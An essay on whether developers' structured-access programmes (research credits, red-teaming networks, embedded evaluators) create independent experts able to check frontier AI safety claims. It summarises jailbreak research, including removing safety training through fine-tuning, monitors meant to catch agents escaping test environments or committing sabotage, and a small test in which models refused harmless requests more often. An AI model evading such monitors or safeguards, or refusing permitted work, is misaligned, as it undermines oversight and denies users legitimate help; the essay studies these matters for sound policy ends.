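# Whether structured access to AI models creates independent experts who can check developers' safety claims

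## What structured access is, and what would count as independent expertise

Structured access means letting outsiders use or study an AI model through controlled channels while the developer keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and sets the terms. To let outsiders examine their systems, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, give researchers free credits, recruit networks of outside testers and give evaluation groups access to unreleased models. Since March 2026, they have also let a few evaluators work inside the company.

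The same companies publish safety claims, meaning statements that a model or practice keeps a given risk acceptably low, along with supporting evidence. Lawmakers have begun to seek outside checks on that evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", and Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance independently. Both assume that there are independent people with the necessary expertise. If there are, many probably learned the work through structured access, which raises doubts about their independence because the developer chose who got access and what they saw.

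### Why the models stay behind an interface

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the first full statement of the approach in *Structured Access* (2022). He starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer who publishes the file cannot take it back, stop it from spreading further, or prevent a user from retraining the model to remove its safety features.

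Publishing only part of the file does not help much. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest got no text. Shevlane argues more generally that "how to" information can rarely be limited so that a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

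Structured access lets people use a model while the developer keeps the model file. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through how the developer trains the model or through procedures such as vetting, usage quotas and monitoring. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could monitor what users did and end their access. Shevlane acknowledges that commercial motives also played a part.

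In the chapter, Shevlane already sketched two ways outsiders might study a closed model. A researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return only the results. Alternatively, the developer could give more access to the model's internals to approved researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. Shevlane left open how deep such study could go before it revealed too much.

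One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replies that governments could regulate who gets access and require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Shevlane also argues that open release would spread power less widely than people suppose, because it lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. This second argument is good, but it applies equally to a researcher with an API key, who can query the model but has no say over which model the developer puts behind the interface, what the developer reveals about it, or how long the key works.

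### Research, red teaming and assurance

People use this access for three different jobs, which discussions of "external testing" often conflate. Research on a model aims at general knowledge, such as when models deceive or how they store facts. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Assurance means checking a safety claim and its evidence so that others can rely on the result. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, also mixes these purposes. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirming safety claims, which is assurance, alongside two other purposes, adding methodological independence and supplementing the company's expertise.

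Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to break out of a test environment early enough for staff to stop it. According to Charnock and colleagues, a reviewer judging such a claim has to find out whether the monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags. Most outside evaluators test the model through an API, where they can't see any of this. Having published well-regarded research on deception in language models, or being able to talk almost any chatbot out of its refusals, does not establish that an outsider can judge the developer's claim.

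Greater access would not be enough either. If the developer shares its logs and the red teamer gets one bad action past the monitor, that result is valuable because a single counterexample can refute the claim. But if nothing gets past, someone has to judge whether the attempts resembled what a real agent would do, whether the developer tested its monitor on the same cases it had used to tune it, and whether anyone reads the flags at night and on weekends. That work is closer to auditing than to red teaming, and skill at red teaming is only weak evidence of skill at auditing.

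### How much an evaluator can see

Access comes in degrees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) splits it into three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

They describe access to the model on a scale common in the field. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the interior, such as log-probabilities (how likely the model considered each fragment of text), or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples). White-box access adds everything else, including the activations (the internal values the model computes as it works), the gradients (how its output would shift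 if those values or the weights changed), and free choice of what to train it towards. An evaluator can have most of this without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

If a model produces a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can directly compute the likelihood of a given wording of that answer. The sampling figure also holds for only one prompt, and nobody can sample all the prompts that users will think of, so a clean black-box result is much better evidence about the prompts the evaluator tried than about the model as a whole. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour.

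Information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's internal test results and its safeguards. A developer may offer only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. With the most access, evaluators would read the full internal reports and transcripts, and could tell whether a model scored low on a dangerous ability because it lacks that ability or because the test failed to bring it out.

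Time is another dimension of access. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. More access on one dimension does not make up for limits on another. For example, a backdoor is still very hard to find from outside, however many documents the developer supplies.

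The paper uses these dimensions to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. The limits in the last column result from what each level does not include.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the result can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to the model, including versions without safety training or filters; chain of thought; the developer's instructions to the model; brief statements about internal tests; details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | The model has certain obvious weaknesses, or basic methods found none | A dangerous ability is absent |
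| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the filters' responses; detailed descriptions of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | A firmer estimate of what the model can do, and of how its safeguards hold up under targeted attack | The developer's full results bear out its summary of them |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and free choice of training target; full internal reports and transcripts; details of training data; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's upper limits, and a check on the developer's reported results | The company's staff and live systems work as it describes |

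Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the EU Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, and they expect it to change. The paper's text describes time at AL1 as minimal, but its table specifies 20 business days. By that table, the one-week tests of the Claude models were too short even for AL1, the lowest level. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

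Developers have real reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. The paper argues that companies can manage most of these risks with technical controls, contracts and on-site work, and that AL2 is clearly within their reach today. That seems right for the security risks, but it leaves open who pays for the staff time.

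All three levels concern tests of what a model can do. Checking a claim about how a company monitors the AI agents on its own systems requires a different arrangement, such as embedded evaluators. These are outsiders to whom the developer gives access much like an employee's to its internal systems, staff and documents.

### The hope and the worry

The hopeful view is that developers who hand out credits, run red-teaming networks and invite evaluators in before any law compels them may be training the people whom regulators will later need, including the staff of any independent verification organisations (bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems). On this view, learning to examine frontier models takes practice on the models themselves, with their odd refusals and sensitivity to wording, and for years only the developers could offer that practice. A legislature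 can require audits much faster than people can learn to do them. People who learned on a developer's terms can also keep the skill after their access ends, and use it on other terms at a regulator or a university.

Some of this seems plausible. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know a developer's systems to analyse incidents there more quickly. Regulators also seem not to have settled what makes an evaluator qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, invited experts to a workshop on that question, with qualification and independence as separate items. If structured access does create independent experts, there should be people who gained their expertise through access programmes and later exposed a fault in a developer's safety claim, preferably a fault the developer would rather have kept quiet.

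The worry is that whoever grants access keeps power over it. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and later founded an institute to promote audits, told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026) that companies were working out the norms on their own and that nobody was forcing them to involve outside experts. Illinois law has since created a duty to hire an auditor, but the company still chooses which one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement because government institutes also test models before release, though they too have relied on access that developers grant.

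A developer can shape a review by choosing which version of the model to share and which documents to leave out, delay it by not handing over the model until a week before launch, or end it by not inviting the evaluator back. It may not need to do any of this on purpose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's account of what she calls capture, in which people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even when no one censors them. This pressure is hard to detect from a published report because it mainly leads evaluators to leave some questions unasked.

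### Four tests

Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and what the results mean, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer under test or the infrastructure provider. For frontier models, those are often the same company. The evaluators must also have the operational capability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. The paper treats all three conditions as necessary. For example, a group may be free to publish but have no secure computing budget, or be well equipped but need the developer's approval for everything it writes.

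AEF-1 is a standard that sets the conditions for a single evaluation. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and last updated it in December 2025. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, it calls for enough technical access (at a minimum open-ended querying, ideally the model's internals), enough computing power for exploratory work, enough time, and autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. It also bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

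Put together, the definition and the standard yield four tests for any arrangement between a developer and outsiders:

- Skill: can these people find faults in a safety claim, including faults in the reasoning and the measurements behind it?
- Access: do they see the evidence on which the claim rests, or only the finished product?
- Freedom: do they choose their own questions, and can they publish the answers?
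- Continuity: could they carry on if the developer's goodwill ended?

The two documents are least helpful for testing skill. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an evaluator works, and Adan and colleagues include competence in operational capability, alongside computing power. Skill deserves its own test because it can grow without any change in the other three, and the hopeful view is that it will grow.

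Evaluators can be free even if the developer has some say over their report. Many agreements include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material before publication, and a report on how to defeat a safety filter should not be published unedited. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) allows a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, while evaluators keep full editorial control. Evaluators would not be free if the developer could cut findings because they are embarrassing.

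AEF-1 looks weakest on continuity of access. An evaluation can meet all its conditions and still be the last that the developer permits. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that the standard cannot deal with the use of future access to influence present findings. He also argues that its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have just left it or are discussing a job there. Evaluators could still declare such ties under the general duty to disclose conflicts. The criticism is that no specific question prompts them to, whereas medical journals, which have dealt with industry money for much longer, routinely ask about past years.

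There is some evidence that continued access to resources and control over them matter as much as control of the questions. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and rated the independence of most of them. Projects rated no higher than "partial" if their African teams designed the evaluation but ran it on computing power or model access that someone else could withdraw. In the two projects rated "high", the teams controlled both the design and these resources. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are so few cases and the paper's definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests. However, the paper reports a similar division of roles in joint tests by government AI institutes.

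### An invented case

Suppose four university researchers have an ordinary API key, which anyone with a credit card can get, and a few thousand dollars in credits from the developer. The developer claims that its safeguards prevent a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon. After some months, the researchers find a way to phrase questions that gets past the safeguards about one time in twenty.

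The researchers do fairly well on skill, since they have found and measured a real fault. We don't know whether they could also critique a hundred-page safety argument, because nobody has shown them one.

They do not have enough access, because they test the released product with its filters on, which is less than AL1 provides. When the model refuses a question, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is blocked from sharing it, and limits on the number of queries may keep their samples small. They also see none of the developer's internal results. Their finding can undermine the claim, but if they had found nothing, that would have been very weak evidence for it.

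Outside researchers choose their own questions, sign no confidentiality agreement, and can publish without anyone's permission. But those who probe models have risked losing their accounts or facing legal threats, so this freedom is less secure in practice.

The group's continuity is weak. A grant from elsewhere could replace the credits when they run out, but nothing could replace the account if the developer closed it, and nobody could repeat the experiment if the developer withdrew the model. On Adan and colleagues' scale, the group would count as partly independent, because it controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that the provider can take away.

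Now suppose the developer is impressed by the paper and invites the four to spend two weeks with its next model before release. They may switch the filters off and read the model's chain of thought. In return, they sign an agreement that lets the company approve whatever they publish. Their access improves a great deal, and their skill probably does too. But they lose most of their freedom, and their continuity is no better, since the company decides whether to invite them again. If no paper follows, outsiders can't tell whether they found nothing or found something they could not report.

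## API access and research credits for academics

The simplest form of structured access is free use of a product the company already sells. OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers prepaid credits for querying their models through the API. Researchers with credits design their own projects and work without supervision from the company, so if access alone is enough to produce independent experts, some are likely to be found in this group.

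### What the two companies give

As of mid-2026, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on any of its publicly available models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation, or a nonprofit that does research, and must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and issues credits four to six weeks later, so someone who applies just after the March round may wait until July or August. Researchers who move to another university have to apply again. OpenAI also asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before applying.

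The terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* are similar. Anthropic grants $1,000, or more in rare cases, for work on safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It reviews applications monthly and receives thousands each month. It replies only to the people it accepts and reserves the right to reject anyone without giving a reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI give grantees the same models that paying customers use. Anthropic keeps nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It also excludes fine-tuning from its programme, although some customers could fine-tune Claude models in a preview on Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's credits work only on public models, with their safeguards on. Both companies hold grantees to the same usage policies as everyone else.

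These terms have barely changed in two years. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, mapped six developers' programmes in August 2024. Anthropic's grant was already $1,000, with no fine-tuning and no exemption from the usage policy. OpenAI revised its programme and reopened it in February 2025. Waiting times have changed more. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* describes an earlier version of its programme, in which researchers emailed two or three sentences about their project and could expect an answer within a few business days. OpenAI's programme may also have narrowed or closed since the summer. In September 2026, *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in an online directory of startup offers, listed the researcher route as no longer available, though that may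 apply only to startups.

A $1,000 grant can pay for a substantial study of common failures, using a few hundred prompts and short answers. Rare failures are more expensive to find. At three cents a try, running a single prompt the 30,000 times needed to be fairly sure of catching a one-in-10,000 behaviour would cost $900. The grant therefore suits research on frequent faults, which are also the ones a developer's own staff are most likely to have found.

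The companies have been more generous to scientists who use their models than to those who study them. Anthropic's programme for scientific research offered up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promised 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models for their own science. Both companies also donated credits to a US government pilot that shares out computing power and model access. OpenAI gave up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic's donation covered ten researchers on climate projects, and Harrington and Vermeulen note that its terms excluded evaluations of Claude.

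Larger sums exist for safety research, but they come with closer ties to developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, whose recipients may also get access to the company's models and research infrastructure under an agreement. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, which puts some distance between the company and the recipients. Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time on safety research for six months with mentors from its staff. A fellow probably learns far more than someone with $1,000 in credits, but works on questions developed with the company's employees.

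### What researchers needed

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access outside research requires, using 66 safety papers sorted by the kind of access they used and interviews with 12 researchers. The needs differed greatly between four types of research. The table compares these needs with what the credit programmes offered in 2026.

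| Type of research | What it needed in 2023 | What credits bought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: measuring what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Large-scale sampling; preferably also fine-tuning and families of related models | Sampling of public models, up to the value of the grant |
| Alignment: making models behave as people intend | Several kinds of fine-tuning; related models; details of how the developer trained them | No fine-tuning of Claude; only the public features of OpenAI's API |
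| Robustness: making models withstand unusual or hostile inputs | Fine-tuning; log-probabilities; gradients | No gradients; otherwise as for alignment |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | The ability to read and change weights and activations | None of this |

OpenAI's public features have at times been quite extensive. In 2024 users could see the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens (word fragments), and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records a public service for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs the user wants. This is grey-box access, and outsiders could get it without having their projects approved. But it was a product that any user could buy, and OpenAI could change or withdraw it for commercial reasons unrelated to research.

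Seven of the 12 interviewees, all at universities, told Bucknall and Trager that access often decided which projects they took on. One said that their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". What the developer's API could do influenced the choice of questions, without the developer putting pressure on anyone. Critics of developers' influence usually worry about a different problem, that researchers will censor themselves to stay on good terms.

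Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned only after publication that OpenAI had not trained that model in this way. This invalidated the explanation, though not the observations. Such mistakes are a serious problem for anyone checking a safety claim, because safety claims usually rest on explanations. A developer might say that a model behaves well because of a certain kind of training, or that it fails a dangerous task because it lacks the ability. An outsider who guesses wrongly about the training gives the developer an easy reason to dismiss the whole critique.

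API access was most useful for evaluation research. Interviewees thought that people who could only send prompts and read answers still had plenty of useful work to do, but expected this level of access to become insufficient as models grew more capable.

### Repeating a result

To dispute a safety claim, an outsider has to be able to run the same test on the same system twice. A developer that provides access through an API can release a new version of the model under the old name, or retire the model. It can also keep the model but change other parts of the system, such as the filters that screen questions and answers or the hidden instructions added to each prompt.

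Suppose a team finds in March that a certain phrasing gets forbidden answers from a model 5 per cent of the time, and in June the same phrasing gets none. The developer may have retrained the model, and the fault may be gone. It may have added a filter that catches that phrasing, in which case a paraphrase could still work. Or it may have flagged the team's account. These possibilities have very different implications for the claim that the model is safe, but the team cannot tell them apart from outside. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report from their own work, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, that when a closed system declines a request, they often cannot tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the question, or the user interface cut off the answer.

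Harrington and Vermeulen cite hidden changes in two real products. OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini image generator added text to users' prompts so that pictures of people would be more diverse. Anyone measuring the models' biases at the time would also have measured the effect of the added text.

In 2024, Google offered fixed versions of Gemini and announced when it would discontinue each one. OpenAI had a technical workaround for pinning a version, but Harrington and Vermeulen judged most of the developers they examined inadequate on this point. A fixed version with a known end date is much better for researchers than a model name whose underlying version may change, but they still have to replicate results before that date. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers keep old models available to researchers after newer ones come out. Otherwise, a developer can answer nearly any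 published criticism by saying, often truthfully, that it concerns a model no longer in use.

### What the access has produced

The best way to judge the credit programmes would be to list the studies that used granted credits to test a specific safety claim, with each study's result and the developer's reply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages do not list the projects they have funded, so an outsider would have to search papers for acknowledgements of credits and then read each one to see whether it tested a claim the developer had made.

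Bucknall and Trager's count comes closest, though it sorts papers by type of access, not by who paid. Of 18 papers by academics, five relied on an API alone, and ten relied only on models that anyone can download. Across all 66 papers, six used only an API. Five of those were evaluations, one was about robustness, and none dealt with alignment or interpretability. The sample leans towards industry because it consists of papers from five AI companies and research groups, plus papers that cited them. It also ends in April 2023, when few capable models had an API. Still, the count suggests that API access had produced a narrow range of work by then.

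Without a record of what the credits paid for, the programmes are not good evidence that access creates independent experts. They don't count against the idea either, because a student who spent $1,000 on a failed project may have learned a lot. The companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing their grants and the resulting papers, as public research funders commonly do. Even a long list of papers would leave some doubt, because many of the researchers could have paid for the queries themselves.

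There is much better evidence that people can learn to find faults through ordinary public access, whoever pays for it. Longpre and colleagues cite 20 papers, nearly all from 2023, on weaknesses that outside researchers found in models after release. Some researchers got past safety training by writing in languages with little training data, and others used everyday persuasion techniques. Three of the papers show that users could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service in ways the developer would struggle to detect. This result weakens the case for structured access, which relies on controls against modification.

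Several people who did this research later co-wrote *A Safe Harbor*, so some of the skill clearly exists, and people who have it have been willing to criticise developers in public. However, they have mostly demonstrated skill in red teaming. Developers seldom claim that a model always refuses harmful requests, which is the claim a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) disproves. They usually claim that the remaining risk is low once filters, monitoring and account bans are taken into account, and a researcher with an API key can test only part of that argument.

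### Suspensions, lawsuits and safe harbours

The same research often breaks the developer's rules. A researcher trying to get instructions for a weapon looks the same to a company's monitoring system as anyone else trying to get them. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. They withhold most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how many cases there were or how reasonable each suspension was. They also say OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

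The one case they describe in detail concerns Midjourney, an image-generation company. An artist found that its model had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars, and later added penalties for this kind of research to its terms of service. This is a clear example of a company using account controls against someone who had published an unwelcome finding, although Midjourney is not a frontier developer and the dispute was about copyright.

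Researchers also fear legal action. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest the danger is smaller than researchers tend to assume. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a system does not break the computer fraud law merely by using it for an improper purpose. If so, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account has arguably only broken the terms of service. But no court had settled the question for AI models, so a doctoral student who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably decide not to become the test case.

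Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily commit to two safe harbours. The legal one would be a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows set rules for disclosing faults. The technical one would protect such researchers from suspension, either by letting universities or nonprofits authorise accounts or by offering a transparent appeal. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said about 350 researchers had signed an open letter in support.

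One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The proposal's legal protection handles this well because it depends on conduct that a court can examine afterwards, and anyone who misuses an answer loses the protection. Protecting accounts from suspension is harder. A suspension is useful because it stops the next dangerous answer, and the model will already have given that answer by the time anyone has examined the user's conduct. Universities could reduce the problem by vouching for accounts, provided that they vet people properly and take responsibility for misuse.

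Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", though the researchers found the scope ambiguous. They had got the company to change a policy despite having no power over it. However, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

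In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling their own programmes more tightly. Neither company answered the reporter's request for comment.

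Neither credit programme included a technical safe harbour in 2026. OpenAI sends researchers who lose their accounts to its ordinary appeals process. Anthropic tells applicants that it will act when their prompts exceed its thresholds for violations, even if they are red teaming. To avoid this, researchers can apply to its bounty programme for jailbreaks or, if they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, have the employee ask the company to exempt their account. Relying on employees makes sense for security, because the company can trust their word more than a stranger's, but it also means that outsiders with personal ties to the company get the most room to test Claude. Longpre and colleagues reported a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024, when knowing an employee seemed to improve an applicant's chances.

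### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Even a researcher with unlimited credits and a full safe harbour could study only the models that developers sell access to, and in 2026 some of the most important safety claims concern other models. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. An outsider testing Fable 5 that week would have had to stop, even if Anthropic supported the work. Before the suspension, a tester could measure how well the safeguards held, but would have learned much less about what the model could do without them.

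Developers also make safety claims about how they use models internally. OpenAI, for instance, says that an AI monitor reviews the full conversation history of its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the logs. A researcher with API access could test whether a similar monitor, built from public models, misses certain kinds of sabotage. That research would be worthwhile, but it would not show whether OpenAI's own monitor misses them or whether anyone reads the alerts.

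Safeguards can also keep researchers from using the full abilities of a public model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that many requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them. For example, a defender may need code that exploits a software flaw to test a patch. A system that cannot tell who is asking will block some legitimate users and help some attackers. The paper therefore recommends that developers verify users and adjust the model's answers accordingly.

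Stating a good purpose does not replace verification and may backfire. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* reports a small test in which four models received the same 100 harmless prompts, with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often with the phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave incomplete answers. Newer models have replaced all four, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

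Verified access would help security researchers a great deal. A firm allowed to use a model to attack its own software also learns first-hand how capable the model is, which is relevant to claims about dangerous abilities. But the developer would still choose whom to verify, and might let researchers use a model for cyber defence without letting them probe its safeguards or publish what it can do.

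### Learning on open models

Researchers can avoid nearly all of these restrictions by working with open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can run such a model on their own machines, read its activations, train away its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were popular with red teamers partly because nobody could close their accounts. Licences can still impose limits, as when Llama 2's terms ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. But a company has no technical means to take back a model that someone has already downloaded.

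The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies and found no grants or mentoring for outside safety research at Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral. All four release open weights, and DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which let researchers study how abilities develop. By Bucknall and Trager's criteria, this access serves interpretability and alignment research far better than $1,000 in credits. The four companies received overall safety grades of D- or F, and the reviewers advised each of them to publish a full safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades and publish far more about how they manage risks, but they keep their frontier models closed. Outside researchers can therefore most closely examine the models whose developers publish the fewest safety claims to check.

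Open models are still excellent for training independent experts. Someone who has learned to find a backdoor in an open model, or to tell from its activations that it is hiding an ability, could use the same methods on a closed model if its developer ever allowed it. They would also have no obligation to the developer, unlike someone who trained as its fellow.

Findings from open models transfer to closed models less well than research skills do. A closed model has different weights and training, and it runs behind filters and monitors that no open release includes. It may also have abilities that open models lack. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called the best downloadable models "maybe borderline viable" for studying certain complex behaviours. Open models have improved greatly since then, but wherever the strongest closed models remain ahead, researchers cannot use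 an open model to study the effects of the extra capability. Running and retraining the largest open models also takes hardware that many university groups cannot afford. A result on an open model can show that a type of safeguard is breakable in principle, but not that a particular developer's version fails. Such a result can still give the developer a reason to produce evidence that its version holds.

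### The four tests

API access helps researchers become skilled at red teaming and at measuring how models behave. They do not learn to assess a full safety argument this way, because developers do not show grantees the internal evidence behind one. It is unclear how much of researchers' existing skill is due to credits, since so much of the visible work used ordinary accounts or open models.

The programmes give grantees enough access to refute a developer's safety claim about the released model, but too little to confirm one. Their access is below AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels.

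The strength of these programmes is the freedom they give researchers, who set their own questions within the company's areas of interest and can buy the same access if the company turns them down. That freedom is limited when research requires breaking the usage policy, as serious tests of safeguards often do. Researchers then need the company to tolerate the breach or, at Anthropic, need a place in its bounty programme or a personal contact on its staff.

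The programmes are as weak on continuity as in the invented case, because other funders could replace the $1,000 but not the account or the model. A researcher who loses both can still use the skill on open models, but not to check that developer's claims.

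## Red-teaming networks run by the developers

Research credits let people choose their own questions but restrict them to models that anyone can use. Members of developers' red-teaming networks can test a model months before release, sometimes without its safeguards, but they test what the developer asks them to and promise to keep what they see confidential. The main example is the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, which grew out of the tests of GPT-4.

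### From GPT-4 to a standing network

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it the same month. More than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model. Their fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or work, and acknowledged that this favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this way of choosing experts probably also favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

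Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 over several months. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. They still found many problems. For example, a chemical engineer got GPT-4 to suggest a possible nerve agent, and a human rights researcher found that the model made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

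OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model. The experts had seen early versions with few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. OpenAI reports that its own staff adversarially tested the released version on 10 March 2023.

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would red team all major public releases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* quotes the pledge, which includes "drawing on independent domain experts". OpenAI announced its red-teaming network the same year, to replace one-off recruitment before each launch with a standing pool of people.

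OpenAI asked that applicants to its red-teaming network have expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It listed 26 fields, from chemistry to child safety, and did not require technical ability or experience with AI. Members might contribute as little as five hours a year. OpenAI picks people for each project and tries to bring in new perspectives, so no member can expect to test every model. Between projects, members can discuss red-teaming practice with one another. OpenAI describes the network as a complement to third-party audits.

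OpenAI has published little about the network's present state. The network's page gives no membership figure and still lists 1 December 2023 as the closing date for applications, though OpenAI once wrote that it might reopen them. The network was still active in July 2025, when 16 members tested ChatGPT agent. In an undated report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes the network in the present tense. As an example of its red teaming, OpenAI cites the 2024 tests of GPT-4o, which involved more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries.

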